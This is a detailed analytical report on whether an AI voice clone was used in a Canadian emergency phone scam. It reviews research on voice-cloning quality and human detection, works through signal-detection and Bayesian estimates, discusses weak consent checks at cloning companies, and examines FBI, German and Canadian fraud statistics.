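| Ma and colleagues (RSE-TTS) | 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds | Speaker similarity of 0.378, 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569 |
| Jin and colleagues | A few seconds upwards | Fast improvement up to about 8 to 12 seconds, then smaller gains |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 seconds to 30 minutes | Voice similarity roughly stable; rhythm and intonation improved up to about 10 minutes |

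The RSE-TTS figures are the least favourable to Arnett, since similarity was still rising at 24 seconds. The test also gave the short samples some advantage, because one part of the voice description always came from the full 24 seconds. But RSE-TTS is designed to be small, and larger systems get more from a short sample.

A longer sample doesn't always improve the result. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish system, describes a mode that continued directly from the sample. When the sample lasted 20 seconds or more, this mode skipped about half of the text. The developers fixed this by changing how the system used the sample.

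Chen and colleagues ran the closest test of the ten-second claim, using Qwen3-TTS. Clones made from ten seconds of English speech scored 0.77 for similarity. Retraining a copy of the system for each speaker on far more audio raised the score only to 0.78, so ten seconds reproduced the sound of a voice almost as well as a much larger collection.

A person's manner of speaking takes a longer recording to capture, because a short clip shows how someone spoke on one occasion and not how they usually pause or stress words. Listeners rated how closely the clones' rhythm and intonation matched a real recording of the same sentence. English clones made from ten-second samples scored 3.13 out of 5, and those from a modified system given ten-minute samples scored 3.53. The modified system had also received extra training, so the longer samples may not explain the whole difference.

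Arnett is right that ten seconds can be enough to produce a recognisable voice, and some systems need less. But "exactly like the person" is an overstatement. When listeners in Baroudi and colleagues' study heard a Qwen3-TTS clone next to the real recording, they picked out the real one in 64 to 73 per cent of rounds, depending on the cloning method. "Anyone's voice" is also too broad, because results are uneven with accents and overlapping speakers.

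McCaw heard only a few sentences over the phone and had no real recording to compare them with, so a clone would not have needed to be exact to pass for Mike. Cloning was therefore technically possible if the callers had a sample of his voice, but nobody has reported that they did.

### Consent checks and downloadable models

Companies that sell voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker consents. In March 2025 the US non-profit Consumer Reports examined six products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

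IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. They asked users only to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming their legal right to clone the voice. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the investigators easily cloned voices with these products from publicly available audio.

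Descript required a recorded consent statement. This check is stronger because it involves the speaker, but Consumer Reports still considered it easy to get round. The organisation called for technical ways to confirm consent and said products with minimal safeguards might break existing consumer protection law.

Those findings describe the six products as they were in early 2025, and the companies may have changed their checks since. The alternatives have clearly improved. Anyone can download Qwen3-TTS under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to use and modify it freely, and Zyphra has released ZONOS3-Mini together with its training code. In Clark and colleagues' comparison on clean recordings in four languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1 for similarity, compared with 82.9 for ElevenLabs' current commercial model and 85.0 for Cartesia Sonic 3.6, another company's commercial model.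 The commercial models made slightly fewer word errors.

A company can enforce a consent check because the cloning happens on its own computers. It can refuse a request, close an account and keep records that police might later ask for. A downloaded model runs on the user's computer, so the developer never receives the sample and can't refuse to clone the voice. Adding a consent step to the next version would not affect copies that people already have, and anyone with the code could remove the step. A better check at ElevenLabs or Descript therefore can't stop someone who uses a downloaded model instead.

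Some researchers try to protect recordings by adding faint noise that interferes with cloning. Jin and colleagues found that two such methods, SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC, made clones from most systems sound less like the speaker. Noise-removal software only partly restored the quality. The noise has to be added before a recording becomes public, so it can't protect videos and voicemail greetings that are already public without it.

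## Why a listener accepts the voice as a relative's

A person answering the phone may have to judge whether a voice is human and whether it belongs to someone they know. Most listening tests with voice clones deal with the first judgment, but McCaw's mistake was in the second. If her caller was a man doing an impression, correctly judging the voice to be human would not have protected her.

A cloned voice can bring a particular person to mind even if the listener doesn't notice that a computer produced it. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants judged characters that spoke in clones of familiar voices. They often recognised the speaker and compared the clone with the original.

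### Telling a clone from a human voice

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid copied the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played single clips, half of them real, to 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or computer-generated. Listeners correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

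Listeners in a later British experiment could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 human voices and a clone of each, made from about four minutes of speech. Fifty people heard one sentence per voice. They labelled 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance. A second group of 50 labelled 70 per cent of the clones and 72 per cent of the real voices as human.

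These percentages depend partly on which other voices people hear in the test. When another 50 listeners heard the same human recordings mixed with artificial voices that imitated no specific person, they labelled 81 per cent of the human recordings as human. The generic voices sounded less real, which probably made the human ones stand out. Lavan and colleagues had also removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, though a real conversation would contain both.

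Listeners in both studies knew that some of the voices were artificial. People answering an ordinary phone call don't get that warning, so they are probably even more likely to assume that the speaker is human.

Two studies from 2026 had conflicting results on whether people can detect artificial voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used recordings of scam calls and found that participants did reliably worse than guessing. Those with earlier phishing training still misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people classified voices significantly better than chance. The scam recordings are closer to McCaw's situation, but success in such tests varies with the cloning system and the clips.

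*Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* reports that middle-aged and older adults were worse than younger ones at identifying computer-generated speech, even for sentences they had understood completely. People who were better at hearing emotion in the rhythm and melody of speech were also better at identifying computer-generated speech, regardless of how good their hearing was. The age difference is a concern because emergency scams often target older people, but participants in the experiments did not have to recognise a relative's voice.

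Brief practice may not help people recognize artificial voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, short training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

### Telling one person from another

Barrington and colleagues ran a separate test that is closer to the judgment McCaw made. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning that some of the voices might be artificial.

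Listeners said "same person" for a median of 100 per cent of pairs of real clips from one speaker, and 83.3 per cent of pairs in which one clip was a clone of that speaker. For real clips from two different people, the median was 11.1 per cent, even though the researchers had deliberately paired speakers with similar voices. So the clones usually passed for the right person, and listeners weren't just answering "same person" every time.

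Clones did less well in a much larger test. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 answers from 1,290 listeners about recordings of 100 American public figures. Each listener heard a real recording of a speaker, then a second recording, and said whether the two came from the same person. Pairs of different speakers were matched by gender, age bracket and broad accent group. The table gives the average share of "same person" answers for the main types of pair.

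| Second recording | "Same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Another part of the first recording | 91% |
| The same speaker in a different recording | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners judged the clones to be a different speaker in 41 per cent of answers, but they also judged genuine recordings of the same speaker that way in 31 per cent. People sound different from one occasion to the next, and a stranger can mistake that variation for a change of speaker. Such variation may also explain why Barrington and colleagues got higher figures. Their speakers recorded all the clips for one project, while Tang and Groh took theirs from interviews and podcasts, which vary more in speaking style and sound quality.

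Tang and Groh also compared the listeners' answers with speaker similarity scores from 11 computer models. The best model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that any model could have predicted. At similarly high scores, listeners said "same person" less often for artificial voices than for real ones. A high score may therefore overestimate how much a clone sounds like the person to human listeners.

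### A worked example

A listener who says "same person" to everything will accept every genuine voice and every impostor. To measure how well someone tells voices apart, researchers need two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of same-speaker pairs that the listener accepts.
- The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of different-speaker pairs that the listener accepts.

Signal detection theory combines them into a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

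d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones become negative. A d′ of 0 means the listener can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, and a higher d′ means they can tell them apart more easily.

In Tang and Groh's results for real recordings, H is 0.69 and F is 0.26. The corresponding z values are 0.50 and −0.64, so:

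d′ = 0.50 − (−0.64) = 1.14

When clones of the same speaker replace the genuine second recordings, H falls to 0.59, which has a z value of 0.23. The result is 0.23 + 0.64 = 0.87, so listeners could tell a speaker's clone apart from another person almost as well as they could the real speaker.

The same method shows that asking "is this the same person?" does little to expose a clone. If H is the acceptance rate for genuine recordings and F is the rate for clones of the same speaker, d′ is only 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27. When Lavan and colleagues asked directly whether each voice was human, d′ was even lower, at 0.10 in the first experiment with clones and 0.13 in the second.

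These calculations use averages across many listeners and treat each answer as a simple yes or no. Comparing two clips is more complicated than that, so a fuller model would give different values. The calculations are useful for comparing the conditions within Tang and Groh's test, but they do not measure any one person's ability.

### How well people know a familiar voice

Unlike most participants in these tests, McCaw had long experience of the voice she was judging. Tang and Groh's listeners could not name the first speaker in 78 per cent of trials, and the speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study were members of the public whom the listeners had no reason to know.

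People are much better at recognising the voices of those they are close to. In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan played sounds such as "um" and "mm", lasting 0.59 seconds on average, to couples who had been together for an average of about five years. Participants chose between their partner, a voice they had learned during the study and a third voice they had heard only once. They recognised their partner 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for the learned voice and 47.2 per cent for the third.

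McCaw heard far more than six tenths of a second of speech. But the test gave people only three possible answers, one of which was always their partner, so they would have been right a third of the time by guessing. Someone answering a phone call has no such list. The people tested also talked with their partners for about 35 hours a week on average, and many adults speak to a brother much less than that.

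Kanber and colleagues then changed the pitch of recorded sentences and made the speakers' vocal tracts sound longer or shorter. Participants' recognition of their partner fell with each step away from the original, ranging from 98.9 per cent down to 58.6 per cent. Someone who knows a voice well seems to have a fairly strict idea of how it should sound. This ought to make a sister harder to fool than a stranger, whether the caller uses a clone or does an impression.

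Distress makes recognition harder because it changes the voice. Kanber and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which listeners tried to identify speakers from laughs, coughs, cries and grunts. After brief training on five voices, listeners did better than chance but made many mistakes. In another study, students who knew their lecturers' voices were better than strangers at telling the lecturers apart by their vowels and laughter. The researchers suggested that the students still made errors because they had not heard the lecturers laugh often enough.

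The same explanation could apply to an emergency scam. McCaw may have known her brother's ordinary voice very well but had little idea how he would sound with a broken nose after a crash.

### Clones of people the listener knows

Only a few studies have tested voice clones on people who know the original speaker. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* asked 47 people to rate recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers to rate the same voices. The people who knew the voices rated the clones about the same as the recordings or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. They gave higher ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the original. The strangers tended to prefer the clones to the recordings.

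This suggests that people notice flaws in a friend's clone that strangers miss. But the participants rated the voices' qualities, so the results do not show how often they would mistake a clone for their friend on the phone. Lavan and colleagues, whose experiment used only unfamiliar speakers, say the same clones might be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker's voice in detail.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to McCaw's situation. It involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. Some participants let the researchers clone their voices, and others received a scam call in the voice of someone they knew, apparently from that person's number. The participants found the calls highly persuasive and thought the method would work especially well for family emergencies. The study cannot give a reliable success rate because it had only 14 participants. It also cannot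 show how persuasive the voice would have been alone, because the calls appeared to come from a trusted number.

In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people whom criminals had targeted with AI-generated media. The interviewees had relied on familiar voices and the social context instead of checking whether the contact was genuine. They more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well than of people close to them. This suggests that a close sibling would be harder to imitate, but seven interviews are too few to show by how much.

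The experiments with strangers' voices are therefore a poor guide to how often someone would accept a clone of a brother's voice. They probably overstate the risk in one respect, because their listeners did not know the voices. But they may also understate it, because Barrington, Lavan, Tang and their colleagues all used audio with a wider range of frequencies than a traditional phone line carries. Their identity tests also let people hear a real recording seconds before judging the second voice, while McCaw had to rely on memory.

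Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were more likely to say "same person" about male voices than female ones, but *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* found a bias towards "same speaker" for female voices and young voices. Neither result shows that a brother's voice is particularly easy or hard to fake.

### How a name and a story change the judgment

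Before a phone call, a listener has no particular reason to expect her brother. Once the caller says he is Mike, she only has to decide whether the voice is close enough to her brother's, rather than identify the speaker from the voice alone.

In signal detection terms, expecting a certain person can make a listener more willing to accept a voice as that person's without making her better at telling voices apart. Suppose this expectation leads a listener with the d′ of 1.14 calculated above to accept the person's real voice 95 per cent of the time. The z value of 0.95 is 1.64, so her false-acceptance rate has a z value of 1.64 − 1.14 = 0.50. She would therefore accept a different speaker of the same gender, age group and accent 69 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in the experiment.

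Someone who knew the voice well would make fewer mistakes. If her d′ were 3, she could still accept the real person 95 per cent of the time while accepting only 9 per cent of the other speakers. The 95 per cent and the d′ of 3 are invented to show how expectation works. Nobody has measured either for McCaw or for people who receive these calls.

In the June case, the caller opened by asking Neil, the father, "Do you know who this is?" That question prompts a listener to think through the people he knows and pick the closest match, and he may not consider that the caller is a stranger. Even a rough resemblance could be enough if the caller sounds more like one son than like anyone else in the family.

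If McCaw remembers her call correctly, the voice sounded like someone she knew before the man said he was Mike, so the name cannot explain all of the resemblance. But "someone she knew" is less specific than "my brother", and the caller supplied the name that identified him as her brother.

The crash story and the "lawyer" give the listener reasons besides the voice to believe the caller. Caller ID spoofing, which displays a false number, can have a similar effect. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran ten phone scam experiments on 3,000 people at a university and found that spoofing significantly increased the chance that people would give away their Social Security number.

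These findings make it likely that expectation helped persuade her. They don't measure how much, because none of the studies played the same voice both to people who expected a particular relative and to people who didn't.

### Does fear make people worse at recognising a voice?

A frightened person may listen less carefully. Barrington and colleagues say that people may pay less attention to a voice in real life than in an experiment, and so be easier to fool. They did not test this, and their participants were doing a paid online task with only the voice to think about.

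*Can You Tell It's AI?* examined emotion in the speaker's voice. Its participants often used emotional cues to decide whether a recording was real, and cloning systems are getting better at reproducing those cues. A listener who takes crying as proof of a human caller could therefore be wrong. The results do not show how fear affects a listener's judgment.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* used calls with an urgent request, but based its conclusions on participants' accounts of the experience. It cannot separate the effect of urgency from that of the cloned voice or the familiar number.

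To test the effect of fear directly, researchers could tell some listeners that a relative was in danger and others a neutral story, then play the same voices to both groups. If fear made people worse at hearing differences, the frightened group would have a lower d′. If it only made them more willing to believe the caller, they would accept more voices, both genuine and false, while d′ stayed about the same. This test would be difficult to run ethically because the fear would have to be real.

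Fear may also prompt a listener to help without affecting whether they recognize the voice. McCaw may have doubted the voice and still decided that helping her brother was more urgent than settling her doubts. Her quoted remarks describe wanting to help straight away but do not mention any doubt.

### What "it sounded like my brother" can show

McCaw's description is good evidence that she accepted the voice as Mike's at the time. It also makes an obvious mismatch unlikely, such as a very different accent or a much older voice. It is otherwise weak evidence of how closely the voice matched his, because she was judging a few sentences from memory after hearing a story that explained any difference.

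Her description also cannot establish whether a computer produced the voice, because listeners in Tang and Groh's study accepted other people's real voices as well as clones, though they accepted clones more often.

More detail about the call could help, such as a quick answer to an unexpected question or a sudden change of voice like the one Sam heard in the Vaughan case. If the voice had used one of Mike's favourite expressions, the callers might have known him or studied recordings of him. CP24 quotes no such details from McCaw.

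News reports also leave out most of the people who were not fooled. Suppose a man with no voice-cloning software and no knowledge of the families calls 1,000 people, and 20 of them believe he is a relative. All 20 could honestly say that he sounded like that relative. The other 980 would lose nothing and have little reason to contact a reporter.

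## How strong the evidence is that AI was used

McCaw's memory of the voice can't establish how the callers produced it, so proof of cloning would have to come from a recording or evidence from the callers.

### What would prove that a caller used a clone

Four kinds of evidence could establish cloning in a single case:

- A recording of the call would let a forensic specialist compare the voice with the relative's and look for traces of synthesis. The answer would be a probability. A finding that the voice was human would be less reliable over the phone, because phone lines remove some of those traces.
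- Police could find cloning software on equipment they seize. The software alone would show only what the callers were able to do. A sample of Mike's voice on the same computer, next to a generated file of him asking for help, would leave little room for doubt.
- A voice-cloning company's account records could show who uploaded a sample, what text they entered and when. A downloaded model would leave no such records.
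- A caller could confess, though a guilty plea to fraud would settle the question only if it covered how they made the voice.

A brief search in early December 2026 found no emergency scam for which police, prosecutors or a laboratory had published any of this evidence. Such evidence may exist in a court file or local news story that the search missed.

The closest cases involve officials. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, reported in October that scammers had impersonated a particular sheriff. Vienna.at's *Warning of New Scam with Fake Calls from Fake Interior Minister Karner* reports that Austria's Federal Criminal Police Office has warned of deepfake video calls in which a fake interior minister asked for ransom money in supposed hostage situations. If the police are right, criminals already use this technology on live calls. But a minister's voice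 is easy to find in news clips, while a caller who wants to imitate someone's brother first has to find a recording of him.

### Cases that people attribute to AI

Public databases list some emergency scams as AI incidents, sometimes on little evidence. *AI-Generated Voice Used in Scam Call to Defraud Elderly Woman in Germany* (2025), an entry in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes callers who imitated a woman's daughter and demanded €45,000 after a supposed fatal accident. The entry's stated reason for the label is that a press article said AI was used.

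The title of an AI Incident Database entry alleges that the Montreal ring in the Vermont case used voice cloning. The entry reprints NPR's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025), which describes callers who posed as grandchildren and used technology to make their calls appear to come from the United States. The article mentions AI only near the end, in a general remark about grandparent scams.

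When police raided that ring in June 2024, they caught more than a dozen people phoning elderly victims in Virginia, according to the indictment. This gave police an unusually good chance to find cloning software. NPR's account of the indictment mentions none, though police may have found some and left it out.

The people arrested in these scams often can't say whether AI was used. Greater Sudbury Police, in northern Ontario, received two reports an hour apart one evening in August 2025. In the second, the victim said the caller's voice closely resembled his grandson's. Police arrested two people, but those who collect the cash may know nothing about how the callers made the voice. Even an organiser's admission can leave this unclear. Global News reported that a man named Zanetti, who arranged cash collections for a Montreal-based operation, admitted stealing as much as US$3.5 million. Investigators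 said the callers posed as grandchildren, which they could have done by acting or by using voice conversion.

Most of the remaining evidence is the victims' own certainty. A man named Schildhorn told a US hearing in November 2023 that he had "no doubt" he had heard his son's voice, with its exact cadence, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. The Crawford family of Ontario also suspected AI after a caller convinced Marilyn Crawford that he was her grandson, though she thought the voice sounded slightly different. *Her grandson's voice said he was under arrest*, a CBC News story from March 2025, dates that call to 2021, more than a year before VALL-E was shown to imitate a voice from a three-second sample. A clone was possible in 2021, but making one from a short clip would have been harder than it is now.

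A Montreal family has a better argument that AI was used. In CTV News' *'The voice was almost identical'*, Bruno Aiezza described a call to his mother from someone posing as his son, Giordano. He said the caller had Giordano's mannerisms, used his nicknames and pronounced "Giordano" the way he did. "It had to have been AI," Aiezza said. The pronunciation is the most useful detail because a clone could pick it up from a sample, while an impressionist who had never heard Giordano speak could match it only by luck. The nicknames are weaker evidence because cloning software doesn't supply them. The callers had probably learned something about the family, which would help them with or without a clone.

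Police in Rostock, Germany, were more cautious about a call in July 2026, the same month as McCaw's. They said an 80-year-old woman initially believed the story because the voice so closely resembled her daughter's, but they did not attribute the voice to AI. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*, which describes the case, says nobody checked whether AI was used.

Notebookcheck also cites three frauds in Bavaria on one afternoon in April 2026, all conducted in Russian. It argues that anyone who could negotiate freely in Russian and answer an 89-year-old's questions must have been human. That is a good argument against a prepared recording, but it doesn't rule out voice conversion, in which a human still does the talking.

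### What the FBI's figures count

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) labels complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* counts 22,364 such complaints, with losses of US$893 million. They made up about 2 per cent of all complaints that year and 4 per cent of all losses.

The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI, whether or not anyone has tested a recording. Investment scams account for US$632 million of the losses, so most of the money has little to do with phone calls from relatives. Confidence and romance fraud, the category that includes grandparent scams, had 626 complaints mentioning AI and losses of US$19 million. The full number of complaints in this category may be higher, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints.

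The same chapter describes how criminals use voice cloning to mimic a loved one, then says victims claimed losses of "over $5 million" to distress scams, the FBI's term for emergency scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* therefore attributes the whole amount to cloned voices, but the FBI's wording is less clear. It says the US$19 million in confidence and romance losses had a "likely AI-nexus" but doesn't repeat this for the US$5 million, which could cover every reported distress scam, with or without AI.

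An earlier figure slightly favours the broader reading. According to Stay Safe Online, a US internet safety site, the FBI received reports of about 200 grandparent scams in 2023, with losses of almost US$2 million. If the US$5 million covers all distress scams, reported losses more than doubled in two years. If it covers only those involving AI, total losses must have grown even faster. Both are possible, and the FBI could show which is right by publishing the number of distress complaints with and without the AI label.

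Complaints to the FBI cover a small part of the crime. Prosecutors say the Vermont ring took more than US$21 million in about three years, or about US$7 million a year. That is over three times the losses from all the grandparent scams reported to the FBI in 2023.

Victims can also suspect AI when none was used, or fail to notice it when it was. The FBI notes that investment scams cost over US$8 billion, far more than the US$632 million linked to AI, and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because much of the other fraud may have involved no AI. But the concern is reasonable, since victims who don't suspect a clone won't mention one. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6 per cent of their complaints, compared with 2.2 per cent for all ages. They may have been less aware of it or faced different kinds of fraud.

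Other victims may mistake a person's good impression for AI because they have read about cloning. Notebookcheck reports on a listening study at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security in which people identified 72.7 per cent of real recordings as real in 2021 but 64.1 per cent in 2026. Accuracy on fakes barely changed. If people are growing more suspicious of real voices, complaints that mention AI could increase even if criminals' methods stayed the same.

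German police statistics don't have this problem because they don't record AI use. Notebookcheck reports that grandparent scams and similar "shock calls" fell from 6,658 cases to 4,798 in 2025, while losses rose to €49 million. More convincing AI voices could explain the higher loss per case, but so could better lists of wealthy targets.

### Canadian losses from 2021 to 2025

The published Canadian figures cover all emergency scams, regardless of how the callers produced the voice. Yearly losses have to be pieced together from several sources. The Meaford Independent's *OPP, RCMP, and CAFC Raise Awareness* gives losses for 2021 and an initial figure of more than $9.2 million for 2022. CTV News' *Emergency Grandparent scam on the rise* (2023) later put the 2022 losses at $9.4 million. CP24 reported the 2023 total from the Ontario Provincial Police, and the CBC story about the Crawfords gives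 the 2024 total.

No exact figure turned up for losses to emergency scams in 2025. They are not among the ten costliest frauds in the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Top 10 frauds in 2025*. The tenth, prize fraud, cost $5.7 million, so losses to emergency scams should have been no higher than that.

| Year | Reported losses to emergency scams | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.4 million | The Meaford Independent |
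| 2022 | $9.4 million | CTV News |
| 2023 | $11.3 million | CP24 |
| 2024 | Nearly $3 million | CBC News |
| 2025 | No more than about $5.7 million | Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre |

The 2023 total looks odd because CTV News and Sarnia News Today's *Losses due to Grandparent and Emergency scams expected to top last year* (2023) both put losses for the first half of that year at $9.2 million, which leaves only $2.1 million for the second half. Someone may have confused the half-year figure with the original total for 2022, which was also $9.2 million.

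But the drop in losses in mid-2023 may be real. Losses averaged about $350,000 a month in the second half of that year. Police then reported just over $491,000 for 1 January to 16 February 2024, or roughly $320,000 a month. That is close to the earlier rate and fits the low total for 2024.

The timing doesn't suggest that cloning drove the losses. Losses almost quadrupled between 2021 and 2022, before Microsoft presented VALL-E. Money.ca's *An Ontario dad lost $6,000 to a fake 'son' call* notes that ChatGPT began its rise in 2022, but OpenAI only released it on 30 November 2022, and it generated text, not speech. Losses then fell by about three quarters from 2023 to 2024, while cloning software improved.

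Ontario's figures are also hard to explain by technology alone. The province's losses fell from more than $5.4 million in 2022, according to York Regional Police's *Grandparent scams*, to more than $4.6 million in 2023, according to CP24. Losses in the rest of Canada rose from about $4 million to $6.7 million over the same period. Callers could get cloning software in any province, so differences in where groups were working seem a likelier cause. A few large frauds can also shift the totals. One couple in Newmarket, Ontario, lost close to $100,000 in spring 2022, about 1 per cent of that year's national total.

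Under-reporting makes all these totals uncertain. The Competition Bureau's *Fraud Prevention Month to bring hidden crime into the spotlight* (2026) repeats the estimate that people report only 5 to 10 per cent of frauds. If the same share applied to money lost in emergency scams, the true loss in 2024 would have been between $30 million and $60 million. However, the estimate covers fraud in general and refers to the number of incidents, not the amount of money lost.

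A drop in reporting could have exaggerated the fall in losses after 2023, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If victims reported 10 per cent of losses in 2023 and only 5 per cent in 2024, actual losses would still have dropped from $113 million to about $60 million. The share of losses reported would have had to fall by almost three quarters to account for the whole decline.

Emergency scams are also a small part of the fraud that Canadians report. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Prevention Month 2025* (2025) gives total losses of more than $638 million for 2024, so emergency scams made up less than 0.5 per cent of that. The Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026) does not list them among its five highlighted trends for the first half of 2026.

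None of this shows that cloned calls are rare. The totals would look the same if fewer callers were using clones more often.

### Surveys of cloned calls

CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) carries the headline survey figure "77% lost money to voice scams". CaraComp sells face recognition software, and alarming figures about deepfakes help draw attention to its business. The headline doesn't make clear who the 77 per cent are. If the survey counted only people who considered themselves victims, it would leave out many who recognised the fraud and hung up, and it wouldn't show how many people receive cloned calls.

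Notebookcheck traced the sources of some other popular figures. The security software company McAfee helped spread the claim that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. The claim appeared in a May 2023 McAfee study, and Notebookcheck says the company never published its methodology. The €10.6 billion in losses that people in Germany have cited as an official estimate of AI fraud came from a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 2,000 consumers and covered every kind of fraud.

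Even a company with nothing to sell would struggle to write a good survey question about AI-cloned calls, because most people can't reliably hear whether a voice is cloned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are asked whether they have received such a call, and that 20 have but only 10 of them realise it. If just 5 per cent of the other 980 wrongly think they have had one, that adds 49 people. In total, 5.9 per cent would then report a cloned call, almost three times the true 2 per cent, and most of them would be mistaken. The same problem affects any survey about something rare.

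Official warnings usually don't give a number. The RCMP's *Fraudulent call for help from family members* says the voice "may be altered to sound real". *Deepfakes und Voicecloning* (2026), from CSBW, the cybersecurity agency of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, goes further and says that criminals search social networks for audio clips to use in grandparent scams. This is more useful than a warning about what software can do because it describes what criminals do, but it doesn't indicate how often they do it.

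### How much "it sounded like him" should count

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a victim's description with the base rate, which here is the share of emergency calls that use a clone. If C means that the caller used a clone and S means that the victim says "it sounded like him", then:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C | S) is the probability that a call used a cloned voice, given that the victim said "it sounded like him". The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured them. Suppose that 10 per cent of calls use clones, and that victims say this in 80 per cent of cloned calls and 40 per cent of the others.

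Out of 1,000 calls, 100 would use a cloned voice, and 80 of those victims would give this description. Of the 900 victims who heard an ordinary human voice, 360 would give it too. The chance that a call with this description used a clone is therefore 80 / (80 + 360), or about 18 per cent. That is nearly double the initial 10 per cent, but a clone remains unlikely because most calls wouldn't use one.

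The answer depends heavily on the base rate. It also depends on how often ordinary impressions convince people, as the last column shows.

| Share of calls using clones | Chance of a clone if 40% of victims of uncloned calls say it | Chance if 70% say it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% |

The last column may be closer to the cases in the news. People who pay have usually found the voice convincing, whatever produced it, so their saying so is weak evidence of a clone rather than an impression. But if clones fool more people than impressions do, they will make up a larger share of the calls that lead to payment than of all calls. The base rate for McCaw's case should be the share of clones among calls that led to payment, which is also unknown.

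The broken-nose story could lower the estimate again, because it is a useful excuse for a poor impression. But it may be a stock line that callers use with any voice. The Nanaimo RCMP's *Nanaimo resident loses $2000 in Grandson bitcoin scam* (2025) describes a man calling himself Tom Scott who told a woman in British Columbia that her grandson had been arrested and had broken his nose.

If the injury still came up twice as often in uncloned calls, it would cancel the effect of "it sounded like him" in the first example, and the chance of a clone would return to 10 per cent. This assumes the two details are independent, which may not be true.

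A recording could change this estimate much more. If a forensic test flagged 90 per cent of cloned voices and 1 per cent of human ones, a positive result would raise the chance of a clone from the same 10 per cent to about 91 per cent.

### The case for and against a clone in McCaw's call

The best argument for a clone is that McCaw, who knew her brother's voice well, found the man's voice familiar before he said he was Mike. Unless he guessed the name, the callers had probably researched the family and could have found a recording of Mike.

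However, the caller spoke only a few sentences and claimed an injury that could explain any difference in the voice. A group that phones many families can also make money even if most of its calls fail, so it may have little reason to find and clone a different relative's voice for each one.

The second argument is stronger on the present evidence because it explains everything McCaw described without assuming that the callers had a sample of Mike's voice. But this argument doesn't make a clone unlikely if many successful callers now use voice clones, and no available figures rule out that they do.

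Mike could help by saying where strangers might have heard him speak. If they had no access to a recording of him, a clone would be very unlikely. A public video of him would be weaker evidence for a clone, because many people whose relatives never receive these calls also have videos online.

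## How the cash is collected and who bears the loss

However the callers produced Mike's voice, they made no money until someone collected the cash from McCaw's home. The pickup put them at greater risk of being caught by the police than the phone call did. Her bank was the last business with a good chance of preventing the loss.

### From the bank to the organiser

The victim withdraws the money herself. A teller checks that she is the account holder and pays out, so the transaction looks ordinary in the bank's records. The victim packs the money at home, and a courier takes it to another member of the group. That person then has to get it to whoever runs the calls, which in the Vermont case sometimes meant converting it to cryptocurrency.

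Cash suits this fraud because the group doesn't need a bank account to receive it. Police can follow a transfer to an account in somebody's name, and from there to the next account. If the victim reports the fraud early enough, a bank may be able to freeze whatever is left of a transfer, but it can't freeze cash that a courier has collected.

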